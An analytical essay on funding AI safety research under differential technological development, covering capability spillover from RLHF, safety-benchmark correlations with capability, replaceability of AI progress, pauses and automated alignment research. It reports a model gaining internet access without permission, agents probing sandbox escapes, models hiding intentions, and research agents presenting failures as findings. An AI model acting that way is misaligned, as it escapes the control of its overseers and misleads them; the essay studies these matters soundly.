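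Funders' foresight has to be better than chance to reduce the risk, but it doesn't have to be very good. Suppose a funder has to choose between two programmes in the example with known dates, where the risk of catastrophe is 18 per cent. One would bring the safeguard forward two years and cut the risk to 9.5 per cent, while the other would bring the danger forward two years and raise the risk to 26 per cent. A funder who can't tell them apart and picks at random leaves the average risk unchanged at about 18 per cent. A funder who picks correctly 70 per cent of the time cuts it to about 14 per cent.

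### Influence comes before knowledge

The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology*, is that people have the most influence over a technology when they know the least about its consequences. This affects funding as well as bans. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, for example, help made a difference only if it came early, but the early buyers couldn't draw on decades of experience to judge which technology deserved it.

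Given this dilemma, funders may do best to act partway through a technology's development, rather than at the start or the end. Suppose influence over a technology falls steadily from 100 per cent to zero over 20 years, while understanding of its effects rises steadily from zero to 100 per cent. If the benefit of acting is influence multiplied by understanding, it is 9 per cent of the maximum in year 2, 25 per cent in year 10 and 9 per cent again in year 18. Year 10 is the best time to act, but even then the funder achieves only a quarter of what someone with full understanding could have achieved at the start.

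If better testing and forecasting doubled the speed of learning, understanding would be complete by year 10, when half of the influence remains. The best result would then be 50 per cent instead of 25. So it can be worth paying to find out what a technology will do before paying to speed it up or slow it down.

### Experts who guessed wrong

In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar. According to Sandberg, Ufimtsev was told that his work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors saw no reason to block its publication. American engineers translated his book and used it in their stealth bomber project.

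The censors' job was to prevent this kind of mistake. The story shows that well-motivated experts can miss an important use. It doesn't show how often they do, since people retell it because it is surprising, and nobody has counted the thousands of papers that censors correctly judged harmless.

Even someone who knows what an invention is for may misjudge how people will respond to it. When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether the gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible.

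A safer substitute can also do harm elsewhere. Some early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous if it leaks. Nielsen describes the switch to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a case of the market reducing a risk. CFCs were much safer for people in the kitchen, but they damaged the ozone layer.

Nielsen thinks companies fix dangers quickly when their customers suffer immediate and obvious harm. Three planes of the first commercial jet airliner model, the Comet, crashed in its first year, and other manufacturers soon learned to build safer planes. Companies have much less reason to fix harm that is slow, hard to measure or spread among strangers. Funders also get the least warning of a mistake in these cases.

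### Is a missile shield a safeguard?

Nielsen doubts that differential technological development is a well-defined category. He finds that some thoughtful people call a technology "obviously" defensive, while others, equally thoughtful, call it obviously offensive.

One of his examples is Ronald Reagan's plan to defend the United States against long-range missiles. Many analysts thought such a shield, which seems clearly defensive, would make the United States less vulnerable to retaliation and so more willing to attack first.

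Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 200. If its rival attacks first, 800 missiles get through. If the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 800 of its rival's missiles, the shield can stop the remaining 200. So the shield does little for a country that waits to be attacked, but protects it completely if it starts the war.

The rival can work this out too, and may build more missiles or attack early in a crisis. If the shield halved deaths in a war but made war three times as likely, expected deaths would rise by half. Critics of the shield could be wrong about how governments would behave, but an engineer can't settle that by testing whether the shield works.

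Brain-computer interfaces connect a person's brain directly to a machine. Nielsen has heard people call them defensive because they might amplify human thinking and help people keep up with superintelligent AI. Others fear that companies or governments could use them to influence or even dominate the people who have them.

Both effects seem possible, and the design may determine which matters more. Nielsen asks who would own the devices, how secure they would be and whether there would be open-source versions. A funder may learn more by comparing particular designs than by asking whether brain-computer interfaces in general are safe. For example, it is much easier to justify a grant for making the devices hard to hack than one for making them cheaper.

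Sandbrink and colleagues ask how one technology changes the risk from another, so they don't have to call brain-computer interfaces simply good or bad. This approach doesn't settle the argument about the missile shield, because analysts disagree about how the shield would change the risk from nuclear weapons.

Nielsen also notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended surveillance to reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. But he thinks some judgements are easy, at least for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials and better aircraft safety engineering. He advises re-evaluating technologies regularly and getting independent opinions from varied sources. This is sensible, but it works better when a funder can still cancel a grant than after a discovery that can't be undone.

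### What makes effects easier to foresee?

Sandberg accepts that people often can't tell whether a technology will be good or bad, and he considers the internet, encryption and human enhancement unsettled or deeply contested. But he thinks solar power is fairly obviously good and a new, long-lived environmental poison is fairly obviously bad. He describes several conditions that make a technology's effects easier to anticipate.

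Risks are easier to predict when they come from a feature that defines the technology. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could foresee that nuclear weapons would be more destructive long before anyone built one. The risks of some gain-of-function research, in which scientists modify pathogens to give them new properties, are also easy to foresee. If an experiment is meant to make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, an accident could obviously be disastrous.

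Harms are also easier to predict when a technology improves gradually, because people can extrapolate from earlier versions. Sandberg expected large language models to produce new kinds of scams and disinformation because they extended what language software could already do. The steady fall in the cost of DNA sequencing similarly suggests that people will eventually find it nearly impossible to keep their genomes private. But trends are more useful for predicting how much a known misuse will grow than for identifying one that nobody has thought of.

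Cars spread slowly or unevenly, which gave people time to make them safer. This kind of spread helps only if the early harm is survivable. Even if the number of laboratories able to make a pandemic virus grew slowly, people might get no useful warning if the first accident killed millions.

Technologies with many uses or indirect effects are harder to judge than a direct safeguard such as quantum-safe encryption. The missile shield is hard to judge because its effect depends on how a rival government responds. Ufimtsev's theory was several steps away from any aircraft, which may be why the censors missed its importance.

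### When a safeguard brings the danger with it

Even a funder who correctly identifies a safeguard can do harm if research on it also helps people build the dangerous technology it is meant to protect against. This is an example of technology coupling, in which speeding up one line of research also speeds up another.

Some scientists have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, carried by a modified virus. Such a vaccine could stop a disease before it reached people. But Sandberg warns that the method carries biosecurity risks. Researchers who learn how to make a useful virus spread may also learn how to make a harmful one spread. He notes that delivering the vaccine without a virus could achieve the same result with less risk, so a funder may be able to support the safer method.

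How close is too close? Suppose that every year by which a programme brings the safeguard forward also brings the danger forward by *k* years. In the example with known dates, a programme that speeds up the safeguard by two years changes the four-year unprotected interval to

4 − 2(1 − *k*) years.

If *k* is 0.5, the interval falls to three years and the risk to 14 per cent. If *k* is 1, the interval and the risk stay the same. If *k* is 1.5, the programme raises the risk to 22 per cent, as in the earlier case where the danger came forward three years. Coupling is therefore a reason to reject the programme only if the danger comes forward by at least as much as the safeguard, though weaker coupling still makes the programme less valuable.

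### The dispute over human feedback

In AI, coupling takes the form of capability spillover, the extent to which safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful systems sooner. The best-known dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second rates highly.

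In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did between 2017 and 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He never thought RLHF would be enough to make advanced AI safe. He hoped to develop more ambitious methods that also relied on human judgement, but before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought human judgement was too expensive to be practical. He wanted to make it practical so that people would work on the harder problems.

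RLHF also helped make ChatGPT, which the bank UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and gave RLHF most of the credit.

The critic also argued that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more powerful if they wouldn't have. The first claim is the futility objection again, and the reply in the discussion was much like Bostrom's, that doing something sooner and in a different way matters. The reply to the second was that almost everything has some bad effects, which have to be weighed against the good ones.

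Much of the argument was about whether the work on RLHF was replaceable. Defenders thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that other researchers at OpenAI would have tried RLHF regardless. The critic thought imitation would have produced a much worse product. Participants compared two OpenAI models, only the later of which used RLHF, but disagreed about how much better the later model was. The two may also have been trained on different data, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

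The estimates of lost time were surprisingly small. Christiano guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent while doing this work, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of three years is a little over three days.

For ChatGPT as a whole, a defender noted that $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent of the critic's estimate of yearly AI investment. The defender thought an increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, which would raise the defender's first estimate to three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had done far more damage by starting a race between companies.

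All these numbers are guesses by people with a stake in the answer. Nielsen has also argued that some AI safety work plausibly brought superintelligence closer, and is among those who think it may have done harm overall. Nobody in the discussion estimated how many months RLHF had gained for safety, so even exact figures for the acceleration wouldn't have shown whether the work was worthwhile.

Another defence was that safety researchers are few and aren't trying to make AI more powerful, so most of their spillover must be small. If they are 2 per cent of all AI researchers, and each contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as other researchers do, they account for about 0.2 per cent of progress, or less than four days of progress in five years. This may be right on average, but the critic could reply that RLHF was an exception, and that a few exceptions could cause most of the spillover.

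### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments of this kind with measurements. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. They put the models' results from 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on a common scale, then combined them using the weights that made the score vary most between models. Among 26 chat models, this score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. The researchers then checked whether each safety benchmark, or standard test, ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 100 per cent means an identical order and −100 per cent means the reverse. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent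 with one another.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers like those people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get round a model's refusals | −31% |
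| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which ones would be, and that the result could depend on the details of scoring. For example, they looked at two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while the other measure had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

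The reason is that the Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, while another is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the other, so the first gets a lower, and therefore better, score because it is more accurate.

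### What does a correlation show about research?

A high correlation shows that a company could raise its safety score just by building a more capable model, so a higher score is weak evidence that the company did any special work on safety. It doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable. Richer countries tend to have safer roads, but installing crash barriers doesn't make a country rich. To measure spillover, we would need to know what happens to capability when researchers work on safety, and we can't learn that by comparing finished models.

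A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either. A method that stops a chatbot from insulting its users might leave the chatbot's test results unchanged and still attract customers and investment. The critic of RLHF was worried about this kind of spillover. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't mean a benchmark is any good.

The correlations are more useful as evidence of which safety research is replaceable. If a property improves as models become more capable, ordinary progress will probably deliver much of it without help from safety researchers. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend working on problems that will persist or get worse as models improve. But ordinary progress may deliver a property too late if people need it before they build the more capable model. A better score on one property also doesn't mean less danger overall, since the progress that made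 models more truthful gave them more knowledge useful for weapons.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that scores on some safety benchmarks, including many on ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other tests with the same label. One widely reported bias score appeared to measure reasoning.

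Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Correlations between tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were sometimes near or below zero. They don't conclude that the tests are badly made, because safety may have several dimensions. But the finding means that a low correlation with capability could come from a real and separate safety property, or from tests that don't measure any one thing.

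*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a safety benchmark's scoring rule can affect how closely its results track general capability. In R-Judge, models judge whether records of AI agents at work are unsafe. Their usual R-Judge scores correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the usual score.

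Their results also show that small samples can mislead. Across seven models, there seemed to be a clear trade-off between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues call their own analysis exploratory, and Ren and colleagues' figures for chat models come from a set of models that isn't much larger.

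The connection between test scores and actual harm is weaker still. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how often people make that type of request. One model refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests were almost three times as common, so failures on them would be about six times as frequent, despite the similar refusal rates.

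Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks in predetermined ways. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A funder who relies on benchmarks will therefore mostly learn about dangers that people have already thought of, and will get little help in spotting another case like Ufimtsev's.

### Months of safety for months of capability

Safety research may be worth doing even if it also speeds up dangerous AI somewhat. Suppose dangerous AI systems will arrive in 60 months and an adequate way of controlling them in 84. If a project makes the control method arrive six months earlier and the dangerous systems one month earlier, the period without adequate control shrinks from 24 months to 19. If the dangerous systems arrive eight months earlier instead, that period grows to 26 months.

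Gains have to be compared in months of progress because points on different benchmarks aren't comparable. Suppose a new method raises a safety score by 20 points and a capability score by 3. If the safety score was already rising by 10 points a month and the capability score by 1, the method has gained two months of safety progress and three months of capability progress. Research to raise a safety score that already climbs quickly as models improve is therefore a poor use of money, even when the gain looks large.

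If somebody else would have invented the same method six months later, it can't have brought either safety or capability forward by much more than six months. Defenders of RLHF added that holding back an easy improvement might only create an overhang, a stock of improvements that developers could later apply all at once. In that case, some of the acceleration from RLHF would be temporary. One commenter objected that it would be better still if people then agreed not to rush ahead.

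It is also easy to overstate how much time a project gains for safety when people need more than one safeguard. Suppose they need two methods of controlling AI, one due in 84 months and the other in 80. Bringing the slower one forward six months gains only four, because people still have to wait for the other. If the project also brings dangerous systems forward five months, people spend one more month exposed to those systems without both methods, even though the project sped up its own safeguard by more than it sped up the dangerous systems.

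## What does this imply for choosing AI safety research?

A funder who measures the value of AI safety projects in months has to estimate what other people would do anyway, both to make AI safe and to make it more powerful. If rivals would match any company's advance within weeks, a safety project that accidentally helps one company does little extra harm, and a company that holds back on its own also doesn't delay dangerous AI by much.

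### How replaceable is progress in AI?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which language model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

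These figures exaggerate how often one company overtakes another. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times, but sometimes a company's new model replaced its own old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before its o1 model took over, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months straight. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader.

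Still, small differences between rivals suggest that each is replaceable. In June 2026 the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 0.3 points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The range of uncertainty around each score was more than 11 points wide. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. If OpenAI had never built its model and Anthropic had carried on as before, an almost equally capable model would have come out 47 days later.

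Developers of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are further behind. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured the delay for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took that day's best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average delay was four months. It rose to six months when they required the open-weight model to have the higher score, not just one that wasn't significantly lower.

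Edwards and Emberson think the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models.

Estimates of how far a single open-weight model lags can differ a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on another index, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 came out. But on Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already seven months old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

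Test scores might not reflect useful work, but open-weight models show some sign of catching up at useful work too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

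All these lags are short compared with the time it takes to train a researcher or pass a law. So any one company's AI progress looks highly replaceable.

### What restraint can achieve

Barnett and colleagues go further and think the only real choice about full automation is whether to speed it up or wait for others to start it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi finds a similar view in a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to thezvi, Amodei says flatly that others will go ahead regardless.

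That may describe the choice facing one company well, but the lags are weak evidence of what companies could achieve by holding back together. They measure how quickly followers catch up when they have a leader to follow. Followers can study the leader's products, train their own models on its answers, hire its staff and point to its success when they ask investors for money. If all the leaders stopped, the followers would soon run out of things to copy.

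Suppose the leading companies pause for two years, and the best of the other developers are four months behind. If those developers continue at full speed, they reach the leaders' level after four months and are 20 months beyond it when the pause ends. The most advanced AI is then only four months behind where it would have been without the pause. But if the others slow to half speed once they have nobody to copy, they end up only 10 months beyond the leaders' level, and the delay is 14 months.

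| Who pauses for two years | What the others do | Delay to the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Rivals seven weeks behind continue at full speed | 7 weeks |
| All the leading companies | Developers four months behind continue at full speed | 4 months |
| All the leading companies | The same developers slow to half speed after catching up | 14 months |
| Everyone | Nobody continues | 24 months |

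The half-speed figure is invented, and nobody has tested what would happen. Followers might even speed up, because investors and engineers would move to the companies that were still working. But even if a company is right that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing, it doesn't follow that stopping is useless. In the table, an agreement covering everyone delays AI by about 15 times as long as one company's decision to stop.

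Short pauses, at least, are feasible for companies. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet without permission. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI tightened security and blocked internet access. The pause lasted less than a month, shorter than the typical lead on Epoch AI's index.

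Under the rule for delay, waiting reduces the total risk only if the danger of going ahead falls quickly enough in the meantime. OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, but nobody has measured how much this safety work reduced the risk.

The episode is modest evidence against the strongest claims about competition. A leading company stopped its most important work for a while with no guarantee that its rivals would stop too. But it stopped after its own security failed, when continuing would obviously have been bad for the company. We can't infer from this whether it would stop for a year to reduce a risk that fell mostly on other people.

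### Counting the months a project gains

A funder can compare safety projects by taking the earlier formula for the months a grant gains and subtracting any capability spillover:

net months gained = a(1 − r) − c.

As before, *a* is the gain if other people's plans stayed the same, and *r* is the share of the work that others would have done anyway. The new term, *c*, is how many months sooner dangerous capabilities arrive because of the project.

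Suppose a project would help chatbots give fewer false answers. It would bring a solution forward 12 months, but companies would have done 80 per cent of the work anyway. More reliable chatbots would also attract customers and investment, which would bring dangerous capabilities forward one month. The net gain would be 12 × 0.2 − 1 = 1.4 months.

A second project would develop a way to detect AI systems that hide their intentions. It would bring a solution forward by five months, but others would have done only 10 per cent of the work anyway. It would also bring dangerous capabilities forward by 0.2 months. The net gain is 5 × 0.9 − 0.2, or 4.3 months. That is three times the first project's gain, although the second project looked less than half as productive at first.

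The comparison depends mainly on *r*. The first project would overtake the second if companies would have done less than about 56 per cent of the work on false answers. A funder could learn a lot about that share by asking companies what they plan to do, although the companies might have reasons to exaggerate.

It is easy to overestimate *c* by forgetting that spillover is replaceable too. If companies would have done most of the work on false answers anyway, they would also have caused most of the spillover. If the one-month figure ignored this, the corrected figure might be 0.2 months, and the first project would gain 2.2 months.

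If a project helps only one company, and its rivals would make the same advance seven weeks later, *c* is unlikely to be much more than seven weeks. It can be larger for ideas that nobody else was looking for, or that attract large new investments to the whole industry, as critics of RLHF think it did.

### What the rule leaves out

A project may fail, or it may succeed but go unused. Suppose the work on false answers has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding and, if it succeeds, a 90 per cent chance that companies will adopt it. For the work on hidden intentions, the chances are 30 per cent and 50 per cent. The spillover happens whether or not the project succeeds.

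| | False answers | Hidden intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Months gained if the method works and companies use it | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Chance that it works | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that companies then use it | 90% | 50% |
| Expected months gained | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Months of spillover | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Expected net gain | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The first project is now slightly better, because companies would adopt a solution to false answers quickly, for the same reason they would have worked on the problem anyway.

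A month of protection from one safeguard may also matter more than a month from another. If a month of protection against hidden intentions reduces the chance of catastrophe twice as much as a month of protection against false answers, the second project's expected gain doubles to 1.35 months. After subtracting the spillover, the second project is ahead again, with about 1.2 months to the first project's 0.7.

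These numbers are all hard to estimate, and the rule ignores cost, so a funder would still have to divide the result by each project's cost. The rule is better at identifying bad projects than at choosing between two good ones. A project that others would almost certainly complete anyway, or one that brings the danger forward by as much as the safeguard, is a poor choice under nearly any assumptions about the other numbers.

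### Work that companies need and work they neglect

AI companies have commercial reasons to do some safety research. A chatbot that invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a web page will annoy customers and may get the company sued. Companies will therefore do much of this work themselves, and they have the models, data and staff to do it well. An outside funder may still be useful if companies would act too late or can't easily provide something themselves, such as a test that their competitors trust.

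Companies have less reason to study dangers that are distant or that fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. Klinger and colleagues found that company researchers did less work on AI's effects on society. They cite an economic model in which companies race towards whatever pays soonest and neglect research with larger benefits later.

Companies may also neglect alternatives to today's kind of AI. If researchers found that they couldn't make today's kind safe, they would need an alternative that someone had already been working on.

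Neglected research has a low *r*, but researchers also neglect ideas because they expect them to fail, and a funder can't always tell whether they're right. Klinger and colleagues recount that many of the main ideas behind deep learning had been introduced by the 1980s, but people could use them on a large scale only in the 2010s, when there was much more data and graphics chips developed for video games had made the calculations affordable. For decades, the method looked worse than it was because the right hardware didn't exist. Some neglected approaches to AI safety may be in the same position, but others may be bad ideas.

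To judge whether an AI safety project is neglected, a funder needs to ask who would do it, and how soon, if the funder declined. Total global spending on AI safety isn't enough to identify neglected projects, because even a small field can have twenty groups working on one popular problem and nobody working on another.

### Defences against misuse

A company can train its model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and it can watch for customers who ask. Neither measure protects people once somebody can download an equally capable open-weight model, because users can retrain it and nobody can supervise every copy. If open-weight models are four to six months behind, these measures may protect people for only that long, unless open-weight developers find a way to build in restrictions that last.

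Defences outside the model don't depend on who controls it. Better masks, for example, protect people from an engineered virus whichever AI system helped design it. These defences usually cause little capability spillover, and AI companies are less likely to pay for them because they aren't part of the product. But other funders might. Governments already fund vaccines, so *r* is lower for some biological defences than for others.

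Cybersecurity is a harder case because an AI system that finds flaws for people to fix can also find them for attackers. During OpenAI's September pause, its agents discovered that attackers could exploit Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, to run their own code on other people's computers. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had already corrected the underlying error in February, before anybody knew it was a security problem. But they hadn't released a new version, so most users went without the fix for more than six months.

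This example favours funding the dull work of releasing and installing fixes over finding more flaws. A grant to find more flaws would fund work that companies are already building AI systems to do, and might help attackers. A grant to help small software projects release fixes, or to help hospitals install them, would probably have a lower *r* and almost no spillover.

### Governance research

Governance research studies the laws, agreements and institutions that could make AI safer. It rarely makes AI systems more powerful, so *c* is usually close to zero. The difficulty is getting proposals adopted, since even a good treaty proposal has no effect until governments agree to it.

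Amodei thinks governments are much too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. AI systems, by contrast, took only four years, he writes, to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Slow institutions are a reason for pessimism about governance research, but also a reason to start it early. If a law takes three years to pass and two years to enforce, a proposal that isn't ready until the danger is obvious will come too late. The research itself may be quick, and a funder who gets it done a year earlier may bring the law forward by a year, but only if politicians were waiting for the research rather than for public opinion to change.

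Governance research can also affect whether companies hold back together. In the earlier example, a pause by everyone delayed the most advanced AI by 24 months, compared with 14 months if only the leaders paused and the followers continued at half speed. Suppose a project on how countries could check each other's data centres raises the chance of a worldwide pause by 5 percentage points. If only the leaders would pause otherwise, the project adds an expected delay of 0.05 × 10, or half a month. If nobody would pause otherwise, it adds 0.05 × 24, or 1.2 months.

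That is less than the 4.3 months from the work on hidden intentions before we allowed for failure, but more than the half month left afterwards. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a pause delays every danger from more advanced AI, whereas a better detection method protects only against systems that hide their intentions. But a pause helps only as much as people use it to prepare.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

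In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares distinguishes between research that takes years because its steps must be done in order and research that more people can speed up. Testing a method on a thousand examples is easy to divide among many researchers, but developing a new theory is harder to split up if each step depends on understanding the one before.

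Suppose a safeguard needs six years of theoretical work, with each step depending on the last, and 80 person-years of testing that can be done at the same time. With 10 testers, the testing takes eight years, so the safeguard arrives in year 8. With 20 testers, the testing takes four years, but the theory still takes six, so the safeguard arrives in year 6, as it would with 200 testers.

Past a certain point, a grant for more testers has an *a* of zero, even if they do excellent work and nobody else would have paid for them. If the same grant brings dangerous AI forward by three months, it does net harm. A grant that starts the theoretical work a year sooner has an *a* of one year.

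This distinction matters most if, as Yudkowsky has argued, work on dangerous AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI. Suppose that, with today's staff, dangerous AI will take two years of sequential work followed by six years of work that more people could share, while the safeguard will take six years of sequential work followed by four years that more people could share. Dangerous AI then arrives in year 8 and the safeguard in year 10, leaving a two-year period of vulnerability. If both fields double in size, the shareable work takes half as long, so dangerous AI arrives in year 5 and the safeguard in year 8. The period of vulnerability grows to three years, even though both fields grew at the same rate.

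A funder should generally start sequential research first and leave work that is easy to divide until later, when more people will be available. It is hard to tell the two apart, because research often looks sequential only in hindsight, after people have forgotten the alternatives. If 20 theorists try different approaches, one of them may find a shorter route, so extra people can sometimes speed up even the sequential part. Starting a long line of theoretical work now is also risky, because AI systems may change so much in six years that the theory no longer applies.

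### Will AI soon do the research itself?

The futility objection can also be raised against funding people to do AI safety research, because the funding might seem pointless if AI systems will soon take over the work. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how close AI systems are to doing this, and both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other AI models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each kind, one group of agents surveyed earlier research. Five others then proposed training methods, wrote each one up as a short paper, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared the results, repeating this process for up to two days.

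The agents' score for each test was the share of the possible improvement they achieved. If training raises a model from 60 per cent to 80 per cent, for example, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues then took the geometric mean of the shares from the three to five tests for each kind of behaviour, so an agent couldn't win by concentrating on the easiest test. Closing half the gap on each of three tests gives an overall score of 50 per cent, while closing 90 per cent on two and making no progress on the third gives zero.

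The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case. But when agents tried to improve the score on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of behaviour, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for that long cost about $130, not counting the computer that trained the models. The human researchers received $150 an hour each.

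Chen and colleagues point out that the contest wasn't fair. The agents could learn from their failures, while the people had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which must have been lucky. More surprisingly, giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them.

In another experiment, an agent using the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its usual safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten kinds of behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The agent was trying to improve the model's score on that same kind of audit, so the result may overstate how safe the model became. Chen and Kirchner are also affiliated with Anthropic, which sells the models that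 did the work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much less clearly defined tasks. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about how to control the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 worth of access to Claude Opus 4.8 to find an answer and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

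They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing, but their judgement was poor. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but chose one after only five hours. The agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. When automated reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

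Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But a second run of one question, using an OpenAI model and different software, produced similar failures. Before the experiments, 12 of the paper's co-authors gave the agents a median 30 per cent chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents didn't, so it would be unwise to assume that their remaining weaknesses will last.

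The two studies are consistent. The same model did well when it could try hundreds of methods and get a reliable score for each, and badly when it had to decide for itself what counted as a good answer. Safety research is therefore becoming replaceable fastest on problems people already know how to measure.

### What to fund before the machines take over

Suppose a human project would produce a safeguard in 24 months. If AI agents can do the same work in three months, starting in month 12, they finish first and the project saves no time. If they can't start until month 30, they finish in month 33 and the project saves nine months. But if the work includes two years of observation that can't be sped up, agents who start in month 30 finish in month 54, and the project saves 30 months. Sequential research like this keeps its value much better than work that agents can do quickly.

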